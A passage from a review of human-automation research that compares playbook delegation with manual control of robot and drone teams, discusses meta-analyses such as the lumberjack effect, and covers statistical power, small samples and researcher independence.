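The word "plays" can also mean either plays alone or plays alongside manual control. In the 2006 RoboFlag study, the slow missions were those in which operators had only plays. Operators in the 2018 MUSIM study could always point a camera or draw a route by hand, so the closest RoboFlag condition is the one that let operators choose freely between plays and manual control. Missions in that condition were, if anything, shorter. The apparent conflict is therefore mostly between these two arrangements.

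The two simulators also measured time differently. An attack in MUSIM ends when the operator fires, so most of the measured time is the operator's work. Mission time in RoboFlag includes the robots' travel across the field and the opponent's actions. A play could save the operator several seconds per order and still lengthen the mission if it sent the robots by a slower route.

Workload may follow a similar pattern. Ratings fell in MUSIM when plays removed much of the work, and rose slightly in RoboFlag when participants had to choose between two kinds of control. This suggests that workload depends on how much work a play removes and how much choosing it adds, but no experiment varied both. Researchers could vary both by giving MUSIM operators either two or eight plays, each replacing either two or six manual steps.

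### More vehicles or more events

Flexible interfaces lost their advantage with eight robots in RoboFlag. In MUSIM, plays with manual control kept their advantage under a higher task load, but the number of aircraft stayed the same. Adding vehicles gives the operator more to keep track of, even when nothing is happening, and more ways to divide the team. With more events, the operator makes decisions about the same vehicles more often, and each extra event may also be another chance for a play to save time.

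RoboFlag probably increased both the number of vehicles and the rate of events at once, because the opposing team grew too. A better test would give operators four or eight vehicles, with events at a slow or fast rate, and compare flexible with restricted control in all four combinations.

Eight is unlikely to be a general limit. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared seven earlier studies and recorded the largest number of vehicles that operators controlled effectively in each:

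| Automation available | Largest number of vehicles |
|---|---|
| An autopilot for basic flight, with at most one further aid | 1–2 |
| Help with navigation, and suggestions about the mission | 4–5 |
| Software that could navigate without prior approval | 8–12 |

The trend fits the argument for delegation, but the researchers had to judge each study's level of automation afterwards. They call their work a meta-analysis, although it compares maximum numbers of vehicles and does not combine measured effects. The upper range includes one-way missiles, which leave little time to intervene, and a study of air traffic controllers, who do not manage the aircraft's missions.

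Cummings, Bruni and colleagues report that one person could control 12 missiles in an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, while Chen and colleagues give the limit in the same experiment as 16. A limit depends on what counts as acceptable performance, which expert observers judged in most of the seven studies. When the researchers instead used a model with penalties for fuel use, missed targets and delays, the best number of combat drones was between two and four, and performance fell significantly beyond about five.

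### When having a choice does not help

Two experiments on other tasks seem to contradict the RoboFlag results. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), people watched and listened for targets with the help of automation. Some could choose among four levels, while others were assigned one. Those assigned a level performed better. The paper warns engineers that operators may want control that doesn't match what they need.

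In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues studied a different choice, how much the software reveals about its reasoning. Greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately, but they were no more accurate when they could choose the amount than when it was fixed.

These choices differ from the one operators had in RoboFlag. Adding manual control to plays let them do something new, such as placing a defender where no play would send it, whereas changing the level of help in a detection task only changes how the same work is divided. Designers can also test a stable task beforehand to find a good fixed level, but nobody can know the best arrangement in advance when an opponent may attack or defend. The ALOA experiment in which operators set the level themselves was closer to the detection task, and the gain from choosing was small.

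People may also make little use of the freedom to choose. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) combined five experiments with 154 participants, who worked with a simulation of a complex workplace and could choose among up to six levels of automation. About 95 percent used one level more than half the time, usually one in the middle of the range. Most participants rarely switched levels, and when they did, the change was usually small.

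If vehicle operators behave in the same way, they will often pick one arrangement and keep it, even when delegation is flexible. The flexibility could still be valuable because they can change the arrangement in an emergency. But average performance over a whole mission would mostly reflect periods when nobody was changing it, so experimenters should report how often participants switched and what happened just afterwards.

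### Reviews and meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into an average effect. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, covers 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 in which either the software or the operator could change what was automated. The comparison was with fixed automation or manual control. The effects below are in standard deviations, and positive numbers favor changeable automation:

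| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Reduction in workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

Johnson gives no separate average for the studies in which the operator made the changes. The figures therefore mix flexible delegation with adaptive automation, and don't show whether the effort of choosing reduces the benefit. Johnson also gives no separate figure for comparisons with fixed automation, so readers can't distinguish any improvement over fixed automation from improvement over manual control.

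The meta-analysis is also hard to check. Its reference list has only 22 entries, some of them theoretical, so readers cannot identify all 35 studies. In the method section, Johnson promises statistics on how much the studies' results varied, but the results do not include them. All three confidence intervals are exactly 0.50 wide, which would be surprising if the outcomes came from different sets of studies. Johnson marks the values as approximate, and they are best read as a rough guide.

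Johnson's review suggests that changeable automation helps more when the demands of a task vary, but it offers this as a principle, without figures. It also describes experiments in which, under high stress, people who controlled the level of automation used more active strategies and felt more confident than people whose software controlled it. Automation that responded to poor performance sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. This result supports the doubts about performance-based triggers that arose from the ALOA experiments.

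An older meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that as software took over more of a task, people performed better while the software worked but worse when it broke down and they had to take over. The average rank correlation between the amount of automation and performance was 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34 after a breakdown, on a scale from −1 to 1. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree has farther to fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the finding in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

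The decline after a breakdown was much steeper in six experiments that compared software that only analyzed information with software that also helped choose or carry out actions. Plays choose actions too, such as a drone's exact route. But a playbook operator still decides which play to call and can work by hand between plays, which may preserve some awareness that full automation removes. In the MUSIM experiment of 2010, operators with high-level plays responded fastest to the event that required manual control, so the general pattern may not apply to playbooks. A play that does not suit an event is also a milder problem than a complete breakdown.

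Two of the 18 experiments involved teams of uncrewed aircraft. In MAUVE, the amount of automation had no significant effect on normal performance. The first ALOA experiment was the only one of the 18 in which more automation made normal performance worse, apparently because participants spent time checking routes. Designers should therefore be careful about applying the average result to vehicle teams.

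Researchers also dispute whether the pattern holds for experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with experienced operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and concluded that the trade-off was absent. Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, partly because the experiment had little statistical power. Responding to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experimental data are a poor basis for predicting performance in complex systems. If so, even a very precise RoboFlag result might be of little use for predicting performance in a military control room.

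### What twelve participants can show

Samples of 12 are common in this research, but within-subjects designs make them more informative than their size suggests. If people's scores under two types of control correlate at 0.7, an experiment in which 12 people try both has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. With 24 people divided into two groups, the difference would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

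Even 0.7 is a large effect. If the true effect on performance were 0.35, as in Johnson's average, the 12-person experiment would have only about a 30 percent chance of detecting it. It would need about 40 people for an 80 percent chance. Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. Here, a difference would have to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so every significant result in the right direction would overstate the true effect by roughly 40 percent or more.

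Interactions are harder still to detect, and the main claims about when flexible delegation helps are claims about interactions. Suppose that plays improve scores by 10 points at a slow tempo and 5 points at a fast one. The average benefit is 7.5 points, while the difference between the two benefits is only 5. If the benefit at each tempo has a standard error of *s*, and the errors are independent, then:

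average benefit / standard error = 7.5 / (*s* / √2) = 10.6 / *s*

difference in benefit / standard error = 5 / (*s* × √2) = 3.5 / *s*

The first ratio is three times the second. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, detecting the difference takes nine times as many participants as detecting the average benefit. MAUVE had three people in each group, so its lack of a significant interaction is almost no evidence that tempo and type of support are unrelated.

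Testing many measures makes false positives more likely. If an experiment has ten independent measures and the interface affects none of them, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one result will be significant. The exact chance will differ in practice because measures from the same mission are usually related. Even so, an isolated result deserves less confidence than one that appears in several experiments. The slower switching with plays in RoboFlag is better supported because a second study found a similar delay at the higher level of automation.

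A confidence interval shows which effects a non-significant result has not ruled out. If plays raised workload by 3 points out of 100, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −6 to 12, the difference would not be significant, but a rise of 10 points would remain quite possible. To argue that plays add no important workload, researchers would have to decide beforehand what rise would matter and then show that the interval excludes it. The workload results from MUSIM in 2018 and from the MIT experiment with adjustable objectives do not meet this standard.

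### Participants, missions and independence

ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022) reviews about 100 papers on controlling several uncrewed aircraft. ASSURE is a research alliance that advises the US Federal Aviation Administration, which generally prohibits one person from flying several drones at once. The review found no field studies that flew vehicles on missions like those planned for real operations. Participants generally had neither a drone pilot's certificate nor other aviation experience, and most simulators did not model flight realistically.

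The review also criticizes the heavy use of ratings. Many studies measured accuracy, but very few measured safety directly, for example by counting collisions, lost aircraft or airspace violations. An interface that helps an operator find more targets could still be unacceptable if it causes one extra collision in every hundred flights, and an experiment with a dozen people would be unlikely to detect that increase.

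Many missions lasted only 5 to 20 minutes, which leaves little time for surprises or for skills to fade. Johnson found no study that measured how well people retained skills over the long term. Two studies tested people's manual performance after they had used changeable automation. One found no significant difference from fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline.

The researchers' interests also matter, because Playbook is a trademarked product as well as a research idea. Miller and Parasuraman both co-wrote the RoboFlag papers of 2003 and 2005 and the MUSIM papers of 2010 and 2011, and Parasuraman also worked on both studies of switching. This does not make the results wrong, and Parasuraman and colleagues did publish the increase in workload and the loss of the benefit with eight robots, neither of which helps to sell a playbook. But researchers who expect an idea to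 work may unintentionally design tasks that suit it or give its failures less attention.

Other groups have found related effects. For example, Goodrich and colleagues, mostly at Brigham Young University, found them with a command for a whole team, the MIT researchers with adjustable objectives, and Lewis and colleagues with the choice of which robot to repair.

These results make it less likely that the benefits of delegation are limited to RoboFlag or to Playbook's developers, but none of the studies repeats the comparison of plays, manual control and the two together. The groups also overlap, since Jacob Crandall worked with Goodrich and later with Cummings at MIT. The most useful experiment to replicate would be the 2005 one with four and eight robots. A team with no connection to Playbook could run it with many more participants, publish its analysis plan beforehand and record every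 order.
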